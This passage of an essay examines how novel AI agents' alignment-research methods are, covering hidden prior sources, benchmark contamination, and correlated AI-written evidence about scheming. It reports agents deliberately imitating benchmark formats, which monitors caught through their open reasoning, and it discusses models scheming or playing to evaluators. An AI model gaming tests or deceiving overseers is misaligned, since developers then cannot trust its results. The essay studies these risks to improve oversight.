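Discovering a hidden source affects each of these claims differently. It does not weaken the claim that the method works, because a trained model's score depends on what the model does, not on who thought of the training. If the best April method were found in a 2015 thesis, its score of 0.94 on mathematics would not change.

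If the thesis contained all or part of the method, the claim that the method is new would be false for whatever the thesis contained. Shin and colleagues' paper already contains the name Overlap Density and the general plan of selecting data this way, but not the four signals.

The possibility of hidden near-duplicates weakens the claim about unsolved problems but doesn't refute it. An agent may be able to recall the answer to a solved problem from its training data, which it can't do for an unsolved one. The agents still chose among hundreds of options, wrote working code and diagnosed their own failures, which they would also need to do to solve an unsolved problem. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence that AI can solve open problems, but those systems had a proof checker to verify their results, and much of alignment has no equivalent.

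Anthropic does not make this last kind of claim about the April agents. It says their success does not mean that frontier models are "general-purpose alignment scientists" and that the team deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

### Is applying known ideas enough?

A reasonable reply is that most research consists of applying known ideas well. Few of the 30 human proposals were radically new either. A company that wants its next model to lie less would accept a method from 2023, but someone still has to find the right method, adapt it and get the details to work. Wen and colleagues note that in machine learning even the right idea fails unless many other things are also right. If an agent can do that work for $4 an hour instead of the $150 an hour a researcher costs, the figures Chen and colleagues give, it is useful even if it never has an original idea.

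The strength of this reply depends on what remains to be discovered. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best alignment researchers will mainly take much more of the experimental work people already do, without a major conceptual advance. If so, agents that recombine published methods could advance the field considerably. But he also expects that getting from there to safe superintelligence will require new concepts and new ways of framing the problem that nobody can test right away. Success with known methods is poor evidence that agents could come up with these.

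Knowing a method's source is useful even to someone who cares only about results. Reading a paper takes less effort than 800 agent-hours of work. The paper may also describe when the method fails, as Shin and colleagues' paper does. In their experiments with artificial data, a student model with too few overlapping examples could struggle even with the easy pattern. The April team learned by trial and error that its methods depended on features of the data.

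### Why alignment ideas are hard to trace, and easy to test

The gaps in paper indexes matter a good deal in alignment because so much of the work, including both Anthropic studies, appears on forums and company blogs. Even people who try to catalogue the field have trouble covering it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers papers and blog posts but leaves out privately shared documents, tweets, code repositories and chat servers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of papers, whose creator was still looking for a good way to add forum and blog posts after publishing it.

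Carlsmith describes alignment as a young field with few experts who could give feedback and few examples of good work to learn from. The experts disagree about which existing research is good, so they may well disagree about whether two arguments are the same. In mathematics, a theorem stated in Lean is at least precise enough to compare with another, but an alignment claim such as "a capable system will resist correction" could be the conclusion of many different arguments or of the same argument worded in different ways.

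Experimental alignment research has a great advantage over the proposals in Si and colleagues' study because its methods are programs, so researchers can run a method and its possible source on the same data. If the agents' four signals choose chat examples better than Shin and colleagues' rule does, the agents added something of value, whatever they took from the paper. If the two do equally well, the differences hardly matter. Each training run in the April study took less than two hours, so the comparison would be quick.

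### When the test has a hidden copy

The hidden near-duplicates discussed so far have been sources for the method, which puts its novelty in doubt. If the training data contains near-duplicates of the test, the claim that the method works is also in doubt.

Chen and colleagues took precautions against contamination. Their agents never saw a test question, a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data, and the operating system blocked access to the held-out tests. But the benchmarks are public, the agents knew the names of those they practised on, and Claude has probably trained on papers that describe them. About 94% of the methods used training examples built from templates. An agent that fills a template with situations "where a user presses the model to lie" may unintentionally write semantic duplicates of questions in a deception test, which would be soft contamination.

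The monitors caught ten deliberate attempts to imitate a benchmark's format, none of which reached the top three. They caught these partly because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing. An agent that imitated a test unknowingly would not mention it in its reasoning.

The held-out questions for power seeking and privacy come from a different part of a benchmark the agents practised on, so a gain on them could be shallow generalization, as with Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries.

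Petri is a stronger test because it generates new situations. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1 on a scale where 1 is safest. For deception, the winning method lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to the safest score, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well in the audit. Some of the benchmark gain may have been specific to the benchmarks, or the audit may be harder. Searching the agents' training examples for semantic duplicates of the test questions would help to decide between these explanations.

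### Ten papers and one argument

Rediscovery could do the most harm where people have no score to rely on and must combine many pieces of evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AIs doing alignment research could lead people to release a dangerous system even if none of the AIs is trying to. Developers cannot safely test whether a powerful model is dangerous by releasing it, so they have to combine indirect evidence into an overall judgement, and people are bad at noticing errors in such judgements.

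In one example, an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals of its own). The risk of scheming looks very low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher if they all depend on one unnoticed assumption.

Some invented numbers show how much higher. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper is certain to get a reassuring result if the model is honest and has a 1/2 chance of getting one if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all ten get reassuring results whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of ten reassuring papers from a scheming model is then 0.2 + 0.8/1,024, or about 0.2,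 and the chance of scheming is about 0.2/1.2, or roughly 17%.

A shared prior source can produce this situation. Suppose a 2019 forum post argued that a certain kind of training makes scheming unlikely, and ten agents working on different questions each reconstruct that argument in new terms. A reviewer who doesn't know the post sees ten lines of reasoning that seem to support one another. If the reviewer recognised the argument, they would count it once, and might also remember the objection that somebody posted underneath. The argument may be sound, and its age doesn't count against it, but it would be a mistake to treat the ten versions as independent support.

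Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated work to be more correlated than human work, since the agents share training data and weights. Consistent with this, Anthropic's agents in the April study quickly settled on a few similar ideas unless the researchers sent them in different directions, and in August nearly all the methods for sycophancy came from one paper. If five copies of a model recommend the same method, that is much weaker evidence than five independent recommendations. The novelty scores have the same problem, because all six judgements of each idea came from Claude models, which may well have overlapping blind spots.

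Chen and colleagues respond that their own study is fairly safe from Bowkis and colleagues' concern because they use a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to test whether a fix works. This is a good defense of the claim that a method works, but no benchmark measures whether the method is new.

The worry is greatest for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. They must judge an idea mostly by how convincing the arguments for it are and how many thinkers seem to have reached it independently. In experimental research, a new experiment may expose a mistaken idea even if many earlier ones repeated it. Carlsmith also warns of sycophancy in AI research, meaning work that plays to the evaluators' biases. Repeating an old argument that the evaluators half remember and already find natural would be an easy way to please them.

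Comparing the papers two at a time would catch the simplest repetitions, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that three or more papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. One of their proposals is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new outputs, and to score these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Ten versions of one argument should shrink to one, which people could then examine properly.

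They and Carlsmith also suggest testing automated researchers on work that people completed after the model's training cutoff. This is a sensible test, as long as someone first checks that no older post already contained the answer.

### What a study should report

Chen and colleagues already do several useful things. Their agents wrote up each method before seeing its results, with at least five references, and the same judges scored human and machine ideas. A study that presents its agents' methods as new should also report:

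- **The closest earlier work for each winning method**, with a part-by-part comparison, the names of whoever searched, and the places they looked, including forums and company blogs. The search should use a description of what the method does, since its name may be new.
- **What the agents had access to**, including their full instructions, starting directions and search logs, and the model's training cutoff. A company that studies its own model can also search the training data for the suspected source.
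- **A direct comparison with the closest earlier method**, on the same data and with the same amount of tuning.
- **The catch rate and false-alarm rate of any automatic novelty judge**, measured on alignment ideas, some of them from forum posts.
- **A search for near-duplicates of the tests**, by meaning as well as wording, in whatever data the agents used for training.
- **Which results share a source or an assumption**, if the study combines them into a judgement about safety.

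Most of this is affordable. If two experts each spent two hours on each of the ten August winners, at the study's researcher rate of $150 an hour, the search would cost $6,000. For Overlap Density, the resulting entry might read: "The closest earlier work is by Shin, Cooper and Sala (December 2024). Their method has the same name and addresses the same problem, but it uses a different scoring rule. The two methods have not yet been compared on the same data."
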